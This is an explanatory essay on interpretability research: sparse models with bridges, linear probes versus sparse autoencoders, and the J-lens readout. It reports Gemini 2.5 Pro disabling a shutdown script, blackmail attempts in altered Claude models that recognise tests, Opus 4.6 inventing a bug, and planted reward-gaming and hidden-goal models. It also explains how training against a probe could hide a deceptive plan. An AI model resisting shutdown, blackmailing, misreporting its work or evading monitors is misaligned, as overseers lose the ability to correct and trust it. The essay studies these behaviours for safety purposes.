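A sparse model would be more useful if we could use it to explain a dense one. Gao and colleagues tried to do this by training a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model. There is a bridge before every attention and MLP layer. The bridge before layer *i* has an encoder *f*ᵢ, which estimates the sparse stream *s*ᵢ from the dense stream *d*ᵢ, and a decoder *g*ᵢ, which does the reverse.

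Training penalises translation errors and also tests mixed runs, which start in one model and finish in the other. If *y* is the dense model's normal output, and *S*ᵢ and *D*ᵢ stand for the rest of the sparse and dense models from layer *i* on, this part of the loss is

Σᵢ KL(*y*, *S*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ(*d*ᵢ))) + Σᵢ KL(*y*, *D*ᵢ(*g*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ)))

The loss is small when switching from one model to the other partway through a run hardly changes the answer. Each of these mixed runs switches only once, so training covers only a few of the 2⁸ = 256 ways to combine two models with a total of eight attention and MLP layers.

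In the first test, Gao and colleagues gave a four-layer dense model a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They found the entry in the sparse model that records the type of mark, calculated the change needed to turn "double" into "single", and sent this change across the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In the second test, they changed an entry that distinguishes "return True" from "while True", which needs a colon after it. The dense model became more likely to write a colon, but the effect was weaker.

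The tests show that a readable part of the sparse model can be used to find a direction that controls the dense model's answer, but not that the dense model computes the answer by the same steps. To show that, researchers would have to translate the rest of the circuit too and check it with the kinds of intervention that expose parasite features.

### Cheaper designs

Other researchers have restricted activations instead of weights. *Sparse Transformer* describes a five-layer model trained on children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can contribute on any token. In a balanced detection test, descriptions of the model's neurons were right 87 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for a dense model with the same loss and 67 percent for a dense model of the same width. On 14 of 15 further prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons gave the model's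 answer at least 95 percent of the probability that the full model gave it.

The dense model with the same loss needed only an eighth as many neurons, so sparsity requires a larger model here too. Across 35 models, the loss was roughly proportional to *M*^−0.038 × *K*^−0.015, where *M* is the width and *K* is the number of active neurons. By this formula, cutting *K* from 64 to 8 requires a model about 2.3 times as wide to keep the loss the same. That increase is small compared with a factor of 100, but nobody has shown that the formula holds for large models or more varied text.

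In *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, Kerce and Fox (2026) split the residual stream in two, so that attention updates one part and the MLP layers update the other. They also limit how attention heads mix information. In a model with 29 million parameters, keeping the heads fully separate raised the loss by 8 percent, and a looser version raised it by 2.5 percent. These figures show how much the design hurts performance, but not how much easier it makes the model to explain.

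*Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) replaces attention with learned vectors called prototypes, some of which come to stand for concepts that people can name, such as "woman". *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) places a layer of explicit concepts just before the output, so every prediction has to pass through them. That layer could show which concepts led to an answer, but it doesn't explain how the transformer computes them.

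Researchers may also be able to simplify a model after training. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports a method that makes a trained model's attention sparse without raising its pretraining loss. The method avoids training a new model from scratch, but it leaves the MLP layers unchanged.

### Would a small model teach us about a large one?

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked in a comment on leogao's forum post announcing the sparse models (2025) how the method would scale to larger circuits, such as those for the goals and principles behind a model's important decisions. These presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that complex behaviour would produce extremely large circuits even if all went well, and that some behaviour may have no simple description.

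In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao responds to the problem of scale by arguing that understanding a small model would show researchers how to build the next one. An interpretable GPT-1 might contain patterns that recur throughout the model, and researchers could use them to design a more efficient method for building an interpretable GPT-2. Sparse training suits the first stage because it requires few assumptions about what researchers will find. His team hopes to continue this process up to models about as capable as GPT-3.

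The bracket example gives this some support, because a weakness found in a sparse model also appeared in dense ones. Sparse and dense models also do poorly on largely the same tokens. But networks can behave alike and still use different mechanisms, and a small model can't contain a mechanism for something it can't do. Studying how a small model closes quotation marks may therefore be little help in understanding how a much more capable one would deceive its users.

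Researchers can also use small models whose parts are known to test the tools they use on large ones. *Sparse Transformer* trained a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder on the same layer and compared what they found with the layer's real neurons. The best matches had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the autoencoder. This result helps researchers choose between the two tools, even if no large model ever adopts the design.

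### Would developers accept the cost?

OpenAI's method of training sparse models is almost certainly too expensive to use for frontier models. If a dense model cost $100 million to train, a sparse one of equal ability would cost $10 billion to $100 billion, and each answer would cost 100 to 1,000 times as much to produce. Gao and colleagues themselves consider such models "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities".

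Even a 2.5 percent rise in loss can take a lot of extra compute to offset. If doubling the training compute lowers the loss by 4 percent, offsetting a 2.5 percent rise would take about 1.5 times the compute, and offsetting an 8 percent rise would take nearly four times. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey, finds that models designed to be interpretable typically do worse than ordinary ones on large, complex tasks. A developer who adopted such a design would give up performance for a benefit that nobody has yet demonstrated in a leading model.

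The drawbacks of training a model to be easier to understand would be easier to justify if they applied to only part of its behaviour. Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged sparse model only on text that involves deception, refusals or the pursuit of goals, while the dense model stays in use. Nobody knows how large that sparse model would have to be. Some gains may come without these drawbacks, since Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 became easier to read after changes that engineers had made to help networks learn.

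## Would partial understanding be enough?

A company deciding whether to release a model may only need to know whether it behaves differently when someone is testing it, or whether its activations show that a user wants help with a crime. Researchers can sometimes answer such questions with tools that explain very little of the network.

### Google DeepMind's case for concrete problems

In December 2025, Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind explained why they no longer aimed mainly at complete reverse-engineering. The results of ambitious work, including their own, had disappointed them. They also thought that most existing methods struggled with the behaviour that now matters most, in which a large model reasons at length and uses other software to carry out a task.

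Their alternative is to start from a goal that would make advanced AI safer, then choose a "proxy task" on today's models that measures progress towards it. For example, if the goal is to find hidden aims in future models, one group could train a secret aim into a model and another could try to discover it. The team tries the simplest methods first, such as reading the model's written reasoning, and develops new ones only if those fail.

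Its main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. The rate of misaligned behaviour in the tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0 percent because the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in them. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations corresponding to this recognition. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8 percent. Sparse autoencoders, despite years of work on them, did no better than this simple method.

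The 8 percent doesn't measure how often the model would misbehave in real use. The subtraction only partly removed the recognition, and it might have had side effects. Subtracting several other directions stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test but didn't lead to more blackmail, so the result depends on which direction researchers choose. But the experiment did show, without a full explanation of the model, that the 0 percent was unreliable.

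In another case, the team could investigate a model's behaviour through its written reasoning and a change to the prompt, without needing its activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority, although the behaviour looked like self-preservation. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied.

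Proxy tasks can mislead too, as Nanda and his colleagues acknowledge. A lie detector that reacts only to explicit admissions such as "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a test and still miss a model that deceives people strategically.

### Plain probes against sparse autoencoders

The team changed direction partly because of a result it had published in March 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, a small open model. They expected an autoencoder to do well on unfamiliar prompts because a few readable dictionary items should capture harmful intent itself. A plain probe can use every entry of the residual stream, so it might pick up accidental patterns in the training prompts.

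The probes' training set had 4,046 prompts, some with added jailbreaks. The 3,850 unfamiliar prompts came from other collections and used different jailbreaks. Some only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| | Training prompts | New prompts of the same kind | Unfamiliar prompts |
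|---|---|---|---|
| Plain probe's score | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Drop when the probe reads the autoencoder's reconstruction | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| The same, after further training on conversations | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The plain probe was almost perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. The best single dictionary item couldn't separate even the training prompts properly. A probe using about 20 items could, and it also worked on new prompts of the same kind, but it was clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. The last two rows of the table help explain why. The reconstruction discards some information that hardly matters on the training prompts but matters much more elsewhere.

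This was one task on one model, but other researchers reached similar conclusions. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on many datasets and found that autoencoders rarely had an advantage. According to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, promising results kept disappearing once the researchers looked hard for a good alternative method.

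The autoencoder did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the training data. One of its items responded to question marks, and it was among the best at separating the two classes because only the harmless prompts contained questions. Smith and colleagues corrected the flaw before the final comparison, so the plain probe benefited too. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods can also reveal such flaws.

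A score of 0.999 suggests that monitoring that takes little compute is realistic, although the jailbreaks in the test were designed to fool the model, not the probe. A probe also detects only what its training examples represent, so someone has to suspect a problem and collect examples of it first. This is why Nanda's team still considers autoencoders useful for finding things nobody expected.

### How the J-lens turns activations into words

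The J-lens, introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026), is another tool for finding the unexpected. It lists the words that an activation tends to make the model produce, immediately or later.

A small change to the residual stream at one layer alters the stream at the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. For small enough changes, a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, describes this effect. Gurnee and colleagues calculated these matrices on 1,000 texts and averaged them:

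*J*ₗ = E[∂*h*_final,ₜ′ / ∂*h*ₗ,ₜ]

Here *h*ₗ,ₜ is the stream at layer *l* and token *t*, and *t*′ is the same token or a later one. To read an activation *h*ₗ, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's usual last steps, a rescaling and the unembedding *W*_U:

scores = *W*_U norm(*J*ₗ *h*ₗ)

The readout consists of the tokens with the highest scores. The averaging matters because an activation for "spider" might raise the score of "8" in a question about legs but not in a story about a garden. Over many texts, these context-specific effects mostly average out, leaving the general tendency to mention spiders.

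Each token in the vocabulary has its own direction at each layer. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the activations that can be built by adding positive amounts of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space accounts for at most 10 percent of the variation in the model's activations beyond what random directions would explain. They compare it to the "global workspace" in a neuroscience theory of the same name, through which the brain makes a small part of its information available to many processes at once.

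### Swapping a spider for an ant

In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appeared in the J-lens readout of the middle layers. To find out whether the model used it, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the activations. If an activation contained 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", it would contain 1 and 5 after the swap, and everything else would stay the same. In symbols, the new activation is

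*h* + *V*(σ(*c*) − *c*)

where the columns of *V* are the two directions, *c* holds their amounts and σ exchanges them. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6, the number of legs on an ant.

They repeated the experiment with 50 questions that require an unstated intermediate step. The swap produced the expected new answer in 70 percent of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and on the larger Opus 4.5, and in 54 percent on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

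The model seems to use the intermediate step to work out the answer. Swaps of the intermediate step typically took effect earlier than swaps of the answer, by about 17 percent of the model's depth. If the "spider" direction had worked only because it already contained some of the answer "8", swapping "spider" for "ant" should have taken effect at the same depth as swapping "8" for "6".

Gurnee and colleagues also compared the J-space with everything outside it. They found a direction for each intermediate concept without using the J-lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The inside part made up about 10 to 15 percent of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as expected on 61 percent of 90 questions. Swapping the outside part did so on 28 percent, and on 6 percent when they held the relevant J-space amounts fixed.

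This is better evidence than many swapping experiments provide. Parasite features arise when researchers search for a direction that makes a particular explanation pass. The J-lens directions came from general text, not from the question about spiders, so this was much less likely to happen. But the swaps failed on almost a third of the questions, even in the larger models. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduced a small example on an open model, so the method isn't limited to Claude.

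The J-lens also misses a lot. When the model read a Spanish passage and was asked to name a famous author who wrote in that language, swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space changed the answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when it was asked to continue the passage, the model kept writing in Spanish despite the same swap. Both tasks require information about the language, but the model seems to depend on the J-space only for the first. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that misaligned behaviour could bypass the J-space in the same way if the model had practised it enough. The lens also has directions only for single tokens, and its readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

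### Looking for hidden flaws

Gurnee and colleagues also used the J-lens to examine a test in which Sonnet 4.5 reads in a company's email that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. Before the model had written anything, the readout included "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers removed a set of directions for words like "fake" and "fictional" and ran six versions of the test 30 times each.

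| | Normal model | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Said it was in a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

If we treat the runs as independent, 180 without blackmail would normally give 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 1.7 percent. With the directions removed, the rate was 7 percent. As with the earlier subtraction, this rate comes from an altered model, so we can't infer from it what the normal model would do in a real company. The increase does show that recognising the test was one reason for the good behaviour, though not the only one, since the altered model still usually refused on ethical grounds.

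Readouts without an intervention are weaker evidence. In one test, a later model, Opus 4.6, failed to find a bug and decided to invent one. The readout included "fake" at the word "add", before the model had written anything about deception. But with so many tokens and layers to look at, some suspicious words may appear by chance, so an auditor can't tell from examples like this one how often the tool raises a false alarm.

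Audits with a planted flaw provide a better test because someone knows the right answer. Nanda's post describes one such exercise, in which researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and others tried to discover it. Autoencoders can help reveal such a goal, but semantic search, which finds text by its meaning, was a good alternative in that exercise. Success in an audit therefore doesn't prove that the auditors needed to look inside the model.

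Gurnee and colleagues tried the J-lens on two models with planted flaws. On ordinary prompts, it showed the words "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit biases in the system that scored it, and "secretly" and "trick" in a model disposed to write malicious code. These words would give an auditor something to investigate, but the researchers already knew what was wrong with each model.

### Descriptions in sentences, and single neurons

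A list of words can't show how the words relate to each other. "Threat" and "user" might mean that the user is making a threat or is facing one. Researchers have therefore trained language models to describe activations in sentences. Barez and colleagues discuss one such approach, LatentQA. Neuronpedia hosts another from Anthropic, natural language autoencoders, in which one model describes an activation in text and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description.

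The rebuilding step makes empty descriptions less likely, but it doesn't ensure that every statement in them is true. Suppose a description says that the model thinks the user is a doctor and that it plans to refuse. If most of the activation concerns the user's job, the second model could rebuild the activation fairly well even if the part about refusing was false. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that the describing model can "hallucinate the cognition you're trying to monitor", and that nobody can trace which part of the activation led to the description.

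No one has established how often these descriptions are wrong. To measure this, researchers would need activations whose content they already know, for example from models with planted goals, and would have to count both false statements and omissions. The error rate might be quite different for goals that developed naturally. Until it is measured, auditors can use the descriptions as leads, but they should confirm them by changing the activations or testing the model's behaviour.

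Researchers in Anthropic's Fellows programme have used individual neurons for detection, steering and auditing. Even if neurons have clear meanings, they have to match a plain probe at detection. A probe trained on a layer's neurons can ignore all but one of them, so it should do at least as well as any single neuron on the training examples. Individual neurons could still generalise better or be easier to check.

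Unlearning, which means removing dangerous knowledge from a model, is a harder case to judge. Switching off the right parts might stop a model from answering certain questions while the knowledge remains elsewhere in the network. Nanda and his colleagues say that autoencoders gave poor results on this task.

### Useful soon, or complete enough to trust?

Nanda's team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and gives extra weight to the possibility that very advanced AI arrives in two to five years. On that timescale, a tool that catches some problems is more useful than a complete theory that may come too late or never. The team considers complete reverse-engineering far out of reach, though it doesn't claim it is impossible, and thinks an extra researcher can usually do more good on practical problems. It would judge ambitious methods by what they achieve on tasks rather than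 by how accurately they reconstruct activations.

One commenter on Nanda's post objected that researchers can rarely foresee what a breakthrough will be good for. Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before developing them. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller steps. Both could be right, since the argument about Newton is a reason for some people, but not everyone, to pursue understanding for its own sake.

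*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes a more specific criticism. Looking inside a model has drawbacks that simpler methods avoid, and a proxy task measures only the result, so the research that survives will be whatever scores well, even if it explains nothing. The subtraction experiment on Sonnet 4.5 fits this description, because it worked even though the researchers knew little about how the model recognised tests. Nanda's team replies that some proxy tasks require understanding, such as finding a planted goal. This is a good answer for goals that researchers can plant, but they cannot use this method for kinds of flaw no one has thought of.

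The main weakness of partial tools is that they can't show that nothing is missing. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety. Gao argues for more ambitious work partly because of a similar worry.

Partial tools may also stop working if developers train models against them. Suppose a probe reads only the first of two numbers in the stream, and a deceptive plan appears there as (2, 0). The probe reads 2, and training penalises that reading. Training could eliminate the penalty by removing the plan or by moving it to (0, 2), where the probe reads 0 but later layers can still use the plan.

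The J-space isn't obviously safe from this. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Afterwards, words such as "honest" appeared in its J-space even without an interruption, and it behaved better. Removing the directions for these new words mostly undid the improvement, so in this case the change in the readout reflected a real change in the model. But the experiment shows that training can alter what the J-lens reveals, and training that directly penalised suspicious words might hide a plan instead of removing it. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping at least one tool out of training and using it only to check the result.

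### Which questions can partial tools answer?

Partial tools work best on questions about a known problem. A simple probe trained on good examples can estimate whether a prompt is harmful. Researchers can remove a model's recognition that it is being tested and see whether its answer changes. If an audit finds a hidden goal and further experiments confirm it, the company has learned something important, even if researchers understand little about the rest of the model.

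Audits can't establish how often a model will misbehave in real use, or that it has no other flaws. A clean audit is still some evidence that a model has no serious flaw, and the strength of that evidence depends on what share of flaws the audit would catch. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 models have a serious hidden flaw, and an audit catches 75 of them without raising any false alarms. Of the 925 models that pass, 25 are flawed, so a model that passes has a 2.7 percent chance of being flawed, compared with 10 percent before the audit.

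But the catch rate would have to be estimated from planted flaws, and natural ones may be harder to find. If the audit catches only 25 of the 100 flawed models, then 75 of the 975 that pass, or 7.7 percent, are flawed. The company would see the same clean result in both cases.

A second audit with a different tool helps only if the two tools miss different flaws. If each catches 75 percent and their misses are independent, about 6 of the 100 flawed models pass both audits, compared with 25 if both tools miss the same ones. Independence is hard to assume here because probes, the J-lens and written descriptions all rely on the same activations, so all three could miss a flaw that leaves little trace in them.
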